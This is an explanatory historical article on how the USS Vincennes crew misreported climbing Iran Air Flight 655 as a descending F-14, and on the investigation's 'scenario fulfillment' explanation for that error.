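# Scenario Fulfillment and the USS Vincennes: How a Climbing Airliner Was Reported as an Attacking F-14

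## The ship, the airliner and the Aegis system

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting a gun battle with Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz. The plane was an Airbus A300 on a scheduled half-hour flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. Both missiles hit, and all 290 people on board died. The ship's captain, Will Rogers III, believed he was firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter.

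The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles for defending ships against aircraft. Aegis also recorded data on magnetic tape, and analysts found from the tapes that the airliner had climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet while sending the kind of code civilian planes use. The same figures had been available on consoles in the combat information center, the room from which the captain and his team fought the ship. But the crew told the captain that the aircraft was an F-14, that it had sent a military code and that it was descending. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, counted five people at five consoles who described a descent. Aegis recorded radar tracks and radio circuits but, as Roberts notes, not the crew's internal voice circuits, so most of what they told one another is known only from their testimony.

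Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings, usually called the Fogarty report, and two endorsements, which are written reviews in which senior commanders can approve or change an investigator's opinions. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each wrote one. Fogarty's team could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony and asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. Drawing on their advice, Fogarty suggested that a petty officer had unconsciously distorted incoming information to fit an attack he already believed was under way. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment". Other writers have blamed the displays, or a mix-up between the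 airliner and a second aircraft. Judging between these accounts requires knowing what the crew had reason to expect that morning and what their equipment could show them.

### What the crew had been led to expect

Iran and Iraq had been at war since September 1980. In March 1984 Iraq began attacking Iran's oil trade at sea, and Iran struck back at neutral shipping, in what became known as the tanker war. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) reprints a count of 543 attacks on ships between 1981 and 1988, 181 of them in 1987. That year the United States put eleven Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag and sent warships to escort them.

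On the evening of 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked one of those warships, the frigate USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's radar operator had asked permission to warn the approaching jet. The officer in charge told him to wait in case it changed course, and by Dotterway's account the ship sent its first warning only after the pilot had fired both missiles. Every captain who came after the Stark knew about this delay and the deaths that followed. Washington then revised the rules of engagement, the instructions that govern when a ship may use force. As Crowe summarized the change, captains in the Gulf did not have to wait to be shot at, and they had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships and crews.

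After an Iranian mine had badly damaged the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms on 18 April 1988. In the fighting that followed, they sank or crippled two Iranian frigates and a missile boat. Eleven Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas that day. One ignored repeated warnings and kept closing on the cruiser USS Wainwright until the ship damaged it with a missile. Most of the fighting took place in the waters where the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 eleven weeks later.

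The Navy ordered the Vincennes to the Gulf two days after that battle, chiefly to counter the Silkworm anti-ship missiles that Iran was preparing to fire from its coast. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the Navy's history director, notes that the Navy's top officer had objected and that no Aegis cruiser had operated in such confined waters before. The ship left San Diego on 25 April and missed two of the exercises that usually came before a Gulf deployment. Its crew saw no combat until 3 July.

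In late June Iran moved at least one F-14, and perhaps three, from Bushehr to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian air force shared with civilian airlines. F-14s flew a patrol from the field every day from 25 June to 2 July. The threat to ships was less clear than the crew's later certainty suggests. The United States had sold Iran the F-14 without equipment for attacking surface targets, and the regional command's message of 26 June described the move as an increased threat to allied *aircraft*. Other messages warned that Iran was refitting its planes to strike ships, and Crowe counted F-14s among those planes. According to Cox, there was no intelligence that Iran had put air-to-surface missiles on its F-14s, though analysts thought it possible. The F-14 was still the newest item in the crew's briefings.

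Intelligence reports had also warned of a possible unusual attack on American forces over the July 4 weekend, and the regional command expected Iran to retaliate for recent Iraqi victories. A standing order, in force since 1986, described suicide attack as the most serious threat, probably from a craft that seemed to be behaving normally until the last moment. An officer who took that order seriously would not be much reassured by an aircraft that behaved like an airliner. Another instruction required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy" until they had reason to change the label.

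Civilian traffic was nevertheless dense. Airlines had ten flights scheduled out of Bandar Abbas that day, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Omani control center in a single week that July. American crews rarely found an airliner suspicious enough to challenge by radio. The U.S. Department of Defense report records 150 challenges by American ships in the region in the month before the shootdown, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and two to airliners.

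On 2 July the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery fired warning shots at Iranian Revolutionary Guard speedboats that were attacking a Danish merchant ship. The next morning a helicopter from the Vincennes went to watch another group of boats and reported that they had fired on it. The Vincennes and the Montgomery closed on the boats at high speed, crossing into Iranian territorial waters, and opened fire four minutes before Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late. The airliner's assigned route, a 20-mile-wide airway called Amber 59, ran straight over the fight. The crew of the Vincennes knew that Iranian fighters had flown during the battle of 18 April, so a plane climbing from Bandar Abbas and heading toward them looked like support for the boats.

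### What Aegis measured and what it displayed

The ship's SPY-1A radar measured an aircraft's distance, bearing and height, and the Aegis computers tracked it over time to calculate its course and speed. The radar detected Flight 655 47 nautical miles away, when it was only 900 feet above the runway. The radar could not show what kind of plane it was, and the operators could not judge even its size from their screens, so an airliner and a fighter looked alike.

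Aegis supplied an aircraft's position, speed and altitude, but a person had to decide whether these belonged to an F-14 or an Airbus. Crowe wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell an aircraft's type, and that this remained "a matter for human judgment". Public accounts did not always make this clear. The Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range*, published that July, said the system was supposed to identify enemy aircraft.

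The main electronic help with that decision was IFF, short for identification, friend or foe. A ship sends out a radio query, and a device on the aircraft called a transponder answers with a code. Sailors and pilots call sending such a code "squawking". The replies come in several modes:

- Mode II is military. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used the Mode II code 1100.
- Mode III serves civilian and military aircraft alike. The control tower at Bandar Abbas assigned Flight 655 the Mode III code 6760, and the airliner sent it throughout the flight.
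- Mode C reports the aircraft's altitude. While a plane was still very low, the consoles on the Vincennes took its height from this reply, and they switched to the radar's own measurement once it had climbed.
- Mode IV is the one by which American forces recognized their own.

As the Los Angeles Times explained, IFF can at best confirm that an aircraft is friendly, and it cannot distinguish a neutral aircraft from an enemy. A Mode III reply was especially weak evidence of a civilian flight, because Iranian military planes had at times used every mode and followed the civilian airways. Airbus had never delivered a plane equipped to send a Mode II reply, so a real Mode II signal from this aircraft would have been strong evidence that it was not an airliner.

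Aegis gave each contact a four-digit track number, which the crew used when talking about it. Ships also shared their tracks over a radio data link, and each ship drew its numbers from its own block so that no two aircraft would have the same one. When two ships reported the same plane under different numbers, the computers merged the reports and kept one number. This happened to Flight 655, which began as 4474 on the Vincennes and soon became 4131. According to Dotterway, who relied on interviews with Rogers, nothing on the console alerted an operator to such a change, and the discarded number could then be reused for another aircraft.

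To examine a track, an operator "hooked" it by selecting its symbol on the console's screen. A small text display beside the screen, the character read-out, then listed the aircraft's track number, identity label, position, course, speed, altitude, distance, bearing and any IFF code that Aegis had matched to the track. The read-out did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the operator had to remember an earlier altitude and compare it with the current one.

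Aegis automatically queried the aircraft around the ship once a minute and matched each reply to a track. The identification supervisor, who checked IFF replies, could also query aircraft by hand with a separate device, the remote control indicator. It read replies only from a chosen span of distance, called the range gate, which did not move with the aircraft he had selected. If he did not reset the gate as the aircraft flew on, the device kept reading replies from the old location, and a code from another aircraft there could appear to belong to the selected track. The system could not always match codes received this way to a track, so they did not always reach the character read-outs.

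The captain and his senior officers sat facing a shared map displayed on four flat screens, each 42 inches square. Symbols marked ships and aircraft, with lines showing their direction and speed. An operator could draw in coastlines and air lanes or attach a typed label of up to 24 characters to any track. That morning the airway appeared as a single line, slightly west of its true center, rather than as a corridor 20 miles wide. The map could not show altitude in real time, so to learn an aircraft's height an officer had to look down at a read-out with the right track selected, or ask.

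### Who sat where

In the Gulf, the Vincennes had to defend itself and coordinate air defense for the American ships in the region, a duty with the radio call sign "Golf Whiskey". The captain reorganized his team for these jobs before arriving. Normally, the anti-air warfare coordinator ran the air-defense team and reported to the tactical action officer, who reported to the captain. The captain instead seated the officer he trusted most in air warfare at his left as air-warfare adviser, with the Golf Whiskey call sign. The tactical action officer, seated at his right, took charge of surface combat.

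| Role | Work on 3 July | Reported to |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | Commanded the ship and decided whether to fire | Regional commander |
| Air-warfare adviser | Directed the air picture, advised the captain and spoke for the ship on the regional radio net | Captain |
| Tactical action officer | Directed the surface battle and the ship's course and speed | Captain |
| Anti-air warfare coordinator | Sat with the air-defense team, ordered radio warnings and worked the missile controls | Air-warfare adviser |
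| Tactical information coordinator | Followed the tracks and passed them to other ships and to the command row | Anti-air warfare coordinator |
| Identification supervisor | Checked IFF replies and reported identities | Anti-air warfare coordinator |

The adviser had served on the Vincennes for five years and was fully qualified to coordinate air defense. Crist described the officer who filled the coordinator's seat on 3 July as inexperienced and qualified only through on-the-job training. Fogarty judged that the new arrangement left this officer acting largely as a console operator. The coordinator and the two petty officers below him in the table sat together in a part of the room called "air alley", away from the captain.

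Their reports reached the captain by voice. He did not normally use his own character read-out because he considered the operators better trained to read one, and during the battle he kept his screen and his hook on the boats. The ship reserved one internal voice circuit for the captain and the heads of each team, but on 3 July many other stations had also switched to it. The load weakened the sound so much that the crew had to keep switching between that circuit and a second one. A petty officer in air alley could speak on the reserved circuit directly to the whole command row, without going through the coordinator or the adviser.

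The regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, was aboard the USS Coronado, in port at Bahrain. He could speak to the Vincennes by satellite radio but had no usable real-time feed of its tracks, so he had to rely on what the adviser told him. Two frigates were nearby. The Montgomery, about five miles from the Vincennes, never found the airliner on its radar. The USS Sides, some 18 miles to the northeast under Commander David Carlson, found it within about a minute of take-off, and its crew had their own readings of the plane's height and IFF code.

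## What the tapes recorded and what the crew reported

### How the investigators worked

On the day of the shootdown, Crist appointed Fogarty, his director of policy and plans, to investigate it. Fogarty reached Bahrain with five officers on the evening of 5 July, and the next day his team began interviewing sailors aboard the Vincennes, the Sides, the Montgomery and the Coronado. Formal hearings ran from 13 to 19 July. The parties were Less, Rogers, the air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer.

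A courier carried the ship's magnetic tapes to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, a Navy laboratory with its own Aegis office. The staff signed for them on 6 July, copied them and "reduced" the data, turning raw recordings into readable lists of positions, codes and operators' actions. They reported their first results by 8 July. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the laboratory copied everything except less than 1 percent of one unimportant tape, and a witness from its Aegis office testified that his analysts had never worked with better data.

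The tapes came from the computers that ran the radar, kept the tactical picture and controlled the missiles. They recorded each contact's position second by second and the buttons operators pressed at many of the consoles. The investigators could work out from the button presses which track an operator had hooked at a given moment, and so what his character read-out had displayed. They compared this with his testimony. Then they merged the tapes, radio recordings, logs and statements into one timeline, underlining every event that came from the tapes.

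This method exposed honest mistakes of memory. One radar tracker, who also read warnings to the aircraft on the military distress frequency, testified that the speeds he gave were about 100 knots lower than those a shipmate gave on the civilian frequency. In the recorded warnings, the speeds the two men gave for successive moments never differ by more than 13 knots. The tracker also remembered the aircraft reaching 12,000 feet at a distance of 25 miles and then descending. The tapes show it climbing through 8,400 feet at that distance, and his own warnings gave 7,000 feet shortly before that point and 9,000 feet shortly after.

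The evidence for what the aircraft did is strong because it comes from several sources. The radar measured the plane's height directly and followed it up to 13,500 feet. The airliner's transponder separately reported altitudes that also rose steadily, reaching 12,900 feet about three seconds before the first missile hit. Witnesses from the Sides remembered a climbing aircraft, and intelligence sources confirmed that it was sending Mode III code 6760.

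Much less evidence survives of what people in the combat information center saw and said. The captain, the air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer used a part of Aegis from which analysts could not extract data, so nobody knows which tracks they had selected. Fogarty had no data tapes from other ships. He asked Iran through diplomats for the flight recorder, the wreckage and the passenger list, but had received none of them when he finished. By the time of the hearings, every witness knew that the target had been an airliner. The investigators could often prove that a remembered altitude was wrong, but they had no recording of the internal voice circuits, so they had to rely on witnesses' memories of when someone had said it.

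### From take-off to the firing key

The investigators gave all times in Greenwich time, three and a half hours behind Iranian time, and all distances in nautical miles. The Vincennes's radar detected Flight 655 at 06:47, when the plane was 47 miles away at an altitude of 900 feet. As the plane crossed the coast, a radar tracker labeled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required. The identification supervisor looked at the airline timetable he kept at his console.

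The crew disagreed about what they heard next. Several remembered an alert from the ship's signals-intelligence room. One man recalled hearing that planes had scrambled from Bandar Abbas. The tactical information coordinator recalled "possible F-4", and the air-warfare adviser recalled "F-14". An operator from the room testified that he had not reported an F-14. Fogarty thought someone in the room had probably raised the first alarm. Crist noted the denial and traced the firm identification to the IFF report that followed.

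At 06:48 the aircraft was 44 miles away at 2,500 feet. Its track number then changed from 4474 to 4131, the one the Sides was using. The old number was soon reassigned to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Cox believes this was the plane the crew later described as descending.

At about 06:50, the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14 on the internal circuit, with an IFF Mode II code of 1100. Aegis was tracking the aircraft at 34 miles and 6,160 feet, and had matched only Mode III code 6760 to it. Two other operators said they had also seen the Mode II code, though Crist concluded that the ship had received it only once. When the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again, he got only a Mode III reply. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had matched the airliner to a stray reply, quite possibly one from a military plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

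In the same minute, one operator labeled the track "F-14" on the large screen display, and the adviser told Less's headquarters that an Iranian F-14 was approaching. The ship's forward gun then jammed with a round in the barrel. To keep the other gun pointed at the boats, the tactical action officer ordered a hard turn at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks and consoles.

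At 06:51, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the adviser told headquarters that the Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. Less agreed, but ordered the ship to warn the aircraft first. Around this time, an officer keeping the event log noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing. He jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

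The ship had already begun its warnings, at 06:49 on the military distress frequency and at 06:50 on the civilian one. Fogarty counted five on the first and four on the second. The regional command's briefing for newly arrived ships had told them that airliners would not answer on the military frequency. The wording of the military warnings changed as the crew became surer of the identification, from "unidentified Iranian aircraft" in the first to "Iranian fighter" in a later one and "Iranian F-14" in the one at 20 miles. Yet the two speakers gave correct altitudes for a climbing plane, rising from 4,000 feet to 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, and were still doing so less than two minutes before the captain fired.

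The aircraft reached the 20-mile point shortly before 06:53. One of the captain's team had asked to fire there, but the captain held back. Crist linked the captain's restraint to the fact that the ship had picked up no radar signals from the aircraft. The captain instead told the crew to illuminate it with fire-control radar, the beam that guides a missile to its target. A warplane may carry a receiver that detects this beam, but airliners normally don't.

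The button records show how badly the team was working by this stage. The missile system supervisor pressed the button requesting a guidance radar 23 times before the anti-air warfare coordinator had completed the necessary authorization. The coordinator was struggling with his own console. It prompted him five times to select a weapon, and each time he pressed some other button.

At 06:53:31 the aircraft was passing 11,400 feet. The tactical information coordinator remembered it at 11,000 feet and 15 miles away, which is close to the actual altitude, and said he then began calling out updates in every gap on the circuit. Fogarty found that the distances and altitudes reaching the captain were correct until about 06:53:45. After that, the coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending.

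At 06:54:00, the aircraft was 12 miles away at 12,370 feet, flying at 380 knots. The captain turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and three seconds later the anti-air warfare coordinator pressed the correct button. The first missile left its launcher at 06:54:22, and another followed one second later. The first struck at 06:54:43, eight miles from the ship and at 13,500 feet. The airliner was still climbing toward its assigned 14,000 feet. It was a little over three miles west of the center of its airway, but well inside the airway's limits.

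Without a recording of the circuit, nobody can establish when the false reports of a descent began. In his endorsement, Crowe put the first one 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away. But the tactical information coordinator testified that he reported declining altitude at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at nine. He remembered no change between 15 miles and 11. On the tapes, the aircraft passed 11 miles at about the moment the captain turned the key, or a few seconds afterward. If the coordinator remembered the distances correctly, his reports came too late to have much influence. Others placed the reports earlier. The adviser recalled a continuous series of them, and another operator recalled hearing at 12 miles that the target had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet.

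### Comparing the two versions

The Vincennes sent a detailed written account of the engagement that evening. The table compares it with the tapes at the start of 06:54, seconds before the captain turned the key.

| | Aegis tapes | The ship's written account |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,370 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Direction | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | 211 degrees | 185 degrees |
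| Mode II code | None | 1100 |
| Mode III code | 6760 | 6675 |

The tapes recorded the aircraft at around 13,000 feet when, by the ship's account, it was nine miles away. That was more than 5,000 feet higher than the altitude in the ship's account.

The identification supervisor, the radar tracker and the man who spoke on the civilian distress frequency all testified to an altitude of 7,800 feet. The supervisor of the ship's air controllers remembered the same altitude at a distance of six miles. Fogarty noticed that Flight 655 had been at 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, while it was falling into the sea. It had also passed that height on the way up, more than 25 miles from the ship. Some of the crew may well have read the number correctly during the fall and later remembered it as an altitude from before the launch. That could explain how the figure got into the written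 account, but not the report of descent that reached the captain before he fired.

Until the last minute, the altitudes the crew remembered were roughly right or too high. The anti-air warfare coordinator recalled about 9,000 feet and 360 to 380 knots, which agrees with the tapes for 06:52. Another operator remembered 10,300 feet at 22 miles, when the tapes recorded 9,200. One air controller remembered 9,000 feet at 30 miles, about 2,000 feet too high, and 9,000 again at 20 miles, which was correct. His later estimates were too low. He gave 7,700 feet for 15 miles, when the aircraft was at 11,000, and 7,000 to 8,000 for the launch, when it was near 13,000. Crowe counted three other watchstanders who supported the tactical information coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but added that they had not clearly reached that belief independently.

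The errors in speed and Mode III code mattered less. An Airbus usually climbed at 350 to 370 knots, and observers had seen Iranian F-14s patrolling at 350 to 400, so the true speed of 380 knots was consistent with either aircraft. A Mode III code could not distinguish them either, and Fogarty attributed the wrong code to imperfect recall. He found the altitude reports harder to explain. The psychiatrist and the physiologist he consulted reached Bahrain only after the hearings had closed.

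### How the errors left the ship

The false identification had reached Less's headquarters by radio before the captain fired. In its first written message about the engagement, sent at 07:10, headquarters described the aircraft only as an "unknown assumed hostile" approaching from the north. At 07:19 the Vincennes radioed that it had shot down an F-14, and at 07:27 headquarters confirmed this to its superiors, adding altitude, speed and IFF code.

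By 14:45 headquarters was more careful, reporting a "probable F-14" and noting that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai. But the ship's detailed account, sent at 16:30, still described a descending F-14 with a military code, and headquarters forwarded it. More than nine hours had passed since the launch, and the tapes that could have corrected the figures did not leave the ship for another two days.

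Crowe repeated these errors in the Pentagon's first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he said the plane was diving outside its normal air corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour and between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Those figures fit the ship's report of 445 knots (512 miles an hour) and 7,800 feet, but the recorded speed was 380 knots (437 miles an hour). His statement about the corridor probably came from the crew's belief that airliners kept to the center line.

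In the weeks that followed, reporters looked for faults in Aegis. The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reported that the ship's main radar had broken down and that sailors had repaired it on 6 June. In August, the paper's *Sources Admit Humans to Blame in Iranair Downing* cited unnamed defense officials who said that the equipment had apparently worked and that the crew, under stress in their first combat, had misread it. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis. Some people in the Pentagon therefore had an interest in a finding of human error. That is a reason to examine the finding closely, but it does not weaken the recorded altitudes, which the transponder and the witnesses from the Sides support.

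The government officially corrected its account on 19 August, nearly seven weeks after the shootdown. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved Fogarty's report, with the changes made in the endorsements, and presented the findings with Crowe. The government now accepted that the plane had been climbing at an ordinary speed inside its assigned airway.

### Findings and recommendations

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed", and that if the captain had relied on its data alone, he might not have fired. The analysts had found no anomalies in the tapes. A routine check after the shootdown found a fault in the antenna that received IFF replies. One of the 16 components that steered its beam was dead, and another was slightly weak. The investigators judged the effect minor, though it might have let in an occasional reply from the wrong direction. Their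 praise for Aegis covered only whether the sensors and computers had worked to specification, not whether the specification suited a captain with four minutes to decide. Both Fogarty and Crowe asked for changes to the displays.

Fogarty found without qualification that Flight 655 had never descended before the missiles struck it, had stayed inside its airway and had sent only a Mode III code. He was equally firm that no one in the US Navy had been negligent or culpable. He judged that the captain had acted prudently on the information he had in the roughly three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Crist and Crowe agreed, though they differed over how much the false altitude had influenced the captain.

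Fogarty also held that Iran shared responsibility, because it had let an airliner fly at low altitude close to a battle. Crowe went further and held Iran principally responsible. He called the flight crew "significantly negligent" for not monitoring the civilian distress frequency and not answering the warnings. Fogarty's findings make that charge hard to defend. He thought the pilot was probably not listening, because he had a heavy workload while climbing out of Bandar Abbas and was in radio contact with two control centers. Fogarty also found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship was addressing.

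His recommendations dealt with the equipment, the crew's organization, training and civilian air traffic. He asked the Navy to:

- consider showing altitude on the large screen display;
- make the range gate of the hand-operated IFF device follow the aircraft an operator had hooked;
- find out why the overloaded voice circuit had weakened;
- study the effects of stress on crews of ships like the Vincennes, and consider a psychological profile for the people who serve in them.

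He wanted a stronger anti-air warfare coordinator on the Vincennes itself. He also thought the air-warfare adviser should no longer have to speak for the ship on the regional radio net, because the extra work had reduced the adviser's ability to assess the aircraft independently.

Fogarty wanted crews trained to tell airliners from attackers. He suggested flying some target drones like commercial planes, with the right codes, close to simulated enemies. He also wanted the regional command to brief arriving ships more thoroughly about civilian traffic. He proposed that, until international authorities could redraw the air routes, airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf. He recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

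Crist rejected three of the recommendations. The declassified report omits their text, but his reasons for rejecting two of them indicate what they concerned. One involved a diplomatic protest or request, and Crist replied that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, was already handling the appropriate parts. Another apparently dealt with the wording of radio warnings, which he thought the regional command had already revised adequately. The censors removed the paragraph containing his reason for rejecting the third.

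He approved the stress study and extended it by asking the Navy to consider including the effects of overload in its battle simulations. He also committed to correcting the instruction on labeling aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies.

Crowe accepted Crist's changes and added his own. He wanted the large screen display to be able to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and he wanted human factors specialists to work on the displays more generally. He also wrote that the air-warfare adviser or the anti-air warfare coordinator should confirm any important report, such as one of descending altitude, that arrived just as the captain was about to fire.

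At the August briefing, Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests to make sure they were ready for combat. He and Crowe also said no officer or sailor would face disciplinary action, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

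## The view that the crew fitted the data to an expected attack

### Where the term came from

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, both of whom had studied combat stress, to judge whether conditions in the combat information center had affected the crew's ability to perceive the data and pass it on. They arrived after the hearings closed on 19 July, and Fogarty signed his report on 28 July, so they had nine days at most to form an opinion.

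The medical experts wrote a statement, which Fogarty attached as Enclosure 18. The Pentagon omitted the sentence mentioning it from the unclassified version that ran to 53 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times. A less heavily censored copy of the Department of Defense report includes the sentence and lists the enclosure as "Statement of Medical Experts". It is unclear whether the Navy ever released the statement. The experts' reasoning is known mainly from Fogarty's summary and a few lines that Crist quoted.

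In his summary, Opinion A.12, Fogarty wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". He thought the tactical information coordinator and the identification supervisor became convinced that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 after the momentary Mode II code. From then on, the tactical information coordinator "appears to have distorted data flow", unconsciously trying to make the evidence "fit a preconceived scenario". Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment". He added that the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, saw the anti-air warfare coordinator as a weak and inexperienced leader and so took the lead himself. Everyone accepted his reports, which "could have influenced" the decision to fire.

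Fogarty hedged his claims about the psychology and its effect on the captain, but not his claims that the two petty officers were convinced or that one of them took the lead because he thought his superior was weak.

Crist was more definite. He thought the petty officer's reports "cannot be logically explained", because the man's character read-out would have shown a steady climb. He called the medical opinion "the most reasonable explanation" and attributed the behavior to fatigue, combat, stress and tension. But the expert he then quoted was tentative: "The concept of 'scenario fulfillment' could seem as applying in this case." Crist's other quotation from the experts comes closest to defining the concept: when a man has no doubt that an enemy is approaching, "the mind may reject incongruent data and facilitate misperception which promote internal consistency."

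The phrase "the concept of" suggests that the expert was borrowing an existing term, but neither Fogarty nor Crist gave a source for it. The only published article among the report's enclosures, from the March 1987 issue of *Signal* magazine, is about testing human stress in command systems. It is uncertain whether the term had been used before.

Fogarty offered scenario fulfillment as a possible explanation, and Crist thought it the best one available. Crowe, who reviewed the report after Crist, did not use the term. He called the misreading of altitude "by far the most puzzling mistake" and wrote that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled it with the data.

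News reports had dropped the qualifications before any of this became public. In early August, The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported a conclusion that stress had "caused" the crew to shoot down the airliner. Time also reported it as a finding that combat stress had led to the misreadings.

### How the error could have built up

In scenario fulfillment, people unconsciously distort incoming information to fit the situation they already believe they are in. On this view, the Vincennes crew strongly expected an attack, a cue seemed to confirm it, and they settled on an identification, then read or remembered later data to match. Their reports became more urgent as the aircraft came closer. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

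The expectation appears in the ship's recording of the radio net it shared with other ships for air defense. In the minute when the radar first detected the airliner, the tactical information coordinator reported "Padre," apparently the code word for an F-4. He had heard talk of a possible F-4 launch. He was therefore treating the contact as a fighter about three minutes before anyone announced a Mode II code. Fogarty dated the conviction that it was an F-14 to that later report. The air-warfare adviser also admitted that the holiday-weekend warning, the F-14s' move to Bandar Abbas and the battle with the boats had influenced his judgment.

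The cue was the Mode II code, and the records of button presses help explain how the identification supervisor came to read it. He hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds, but the range gate of his hand-operated IFF device stayed near the airfield while the plane flew on. The weather made a stray reply more likely. That morning there were "ducts" over the Gulf, layers of air that trap radio waves near the surface and carry them unusually far, so the ship could have picked up a reply from a military plane parked on the ground. Without the intelligence linking code 1100 to Iranian F-14s, the reply would have indicated a military aircraft but not its type.

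The crew then quickly settled on an F-14. On the same recorded net, the tactical information coordinator called the aircraft "Astro", the code word for an F-14, and within about a minute he repeated this to the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal. The Mode III reply to his own query did not rule out a warplane, but it did not support the Mode II report. Crowe noted that only one officer in the room suggested a commercial flight.

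The evidence is weakest for the next step, the distortion itself, because nobody can replay what the petty officer said about altitude. But the tapes contradict a second alarming report, which has received less attention than the reported descent. According to Crist, the adviser told the captain in the last minute and 40 seconds that the aircraft had veered from its flight path into an attack profile. The adviser remembered it turning toward the Montgomery after the captain ordered the crew to illuminate it with fire-control radar. The tapes show its course as 210 or 211 degrees at the 20-mile point and still 211 at the start of 06:54.

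The ship's written account that evening has a similar error. It put the aircraft at a bearing of 005 degrees from the ship, on a course of 185 degrees. Those directions are exact opposites, so the aircraft would have been flying straight at the Vincennes. According to the tapes, the aircraft was at a bearing of 10 degrees at launch and its course was still close to 211, about 20 degrees to one side of the ship, so it was going to pass the Vincennes. The account was written hours later, though, so it cannot show what anyone believed before the launch.

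Other data were already consistent with an attack. The aircraft really was getting closer and speeding up, from 303 knots in the first recorded warning to 385 in the last. An airliner also gains speed as it climbs away from an airport, but the crew could find the acceleration threatening without misreading anything.

The evidence for growing urgency is mostly testimony. The tactical information coordinator said he used every gap on the circuit because he feared that the command row, absorbed in the gun battle, was forgetting "the guy coming in". According to Crist, he was reportedly yelling by the end. One recording, of the last warning on the military distress frequency, also caught some of the excitement in the room. A voice in the background calls "Standard missile, hit Standard missile", apparently telling the anti-air warfare coordinator which button to press.

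Even with all five steps, the explanation does not establish where the error happened. Crist was sure that the petty officer "could not have been reporting from the data displayed" on his read-out. He may have misread the number, or read it correctly but misremembered the earlier one and so mistaken a climb for a descent. Or he may have stopped looking and called out what he assumed an attacker would be doing. Each would count as distorting the flow of data, but a clearer display would help with the first two and would do little about the third. Fogarty himself thought it "entirely possible" that the petty officer had confused altitude with distance, an ordinary mistake that requires no unconscious distortion.

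### How it differs from related errors

Scenario fulfillment is similar to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, weigh or interpret evidence in favor of what one already believes. The crew's treatment of an Iranian P-3 patrol plane is an example of confirmation bias. When the Vincennes challenged the P-3 by radio, about 64 miles to the west, the P-3's crew replied that they were on a search mission and would stay away. The plane later turned toward the ship, and the adviser thought it might be passing targeting information to the supposed F-14. His suspicion was not absurd, but the same movements also fitted an ordinary patrol, and he chose the interpretation that suited an attack. His data about the P-3 were correct, so any bias was in how he interpreted them. In scenario fulfillment, people get the data themselves wrong, for example by reporting a climb as a descent.

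Fogarty separately named task fixation in Opinion A.12, meaning that a person absorbed in one task fails to take in other information. The anti-air warfare coordinator is a good example, since he spent part of the last minute pressing the wrong buttons in response to his console's prompts. He accurately remembered the altitude at 06:52, but for the engagement he remembered 6,000 or 7,000 feet, roughly half the true figure. Perhaps he stopped watching the altitude while he struggled with the console, and later took a figure from what his shipmates had been saying. Fixation can explain why he had no accurate figure, but not why the one he gave was too low.

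Memories can also change after the event. The radar tracker told investigators that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet when it was ten miles away, and added, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." The tapes recorded it at 12,950 feet at that distance. He was plainly sincere, but he may have been remembering the altitude of the falling wreck.

The witnesses also disagreed widely about when the descent began. The operator who had labeled the track "F-14" remembered it already descending at 8,000 feet near Qeshm Island, a point that Fogarty's timeline puts about three minutes before the launch. The radar tracker remembered the descent starting between 25 and 20 miles from the ship, and the tactical information coordinator remembered it starting only at 11 miles. If they had all watched the same descent on their displays, their accounts should have agreed more closely.

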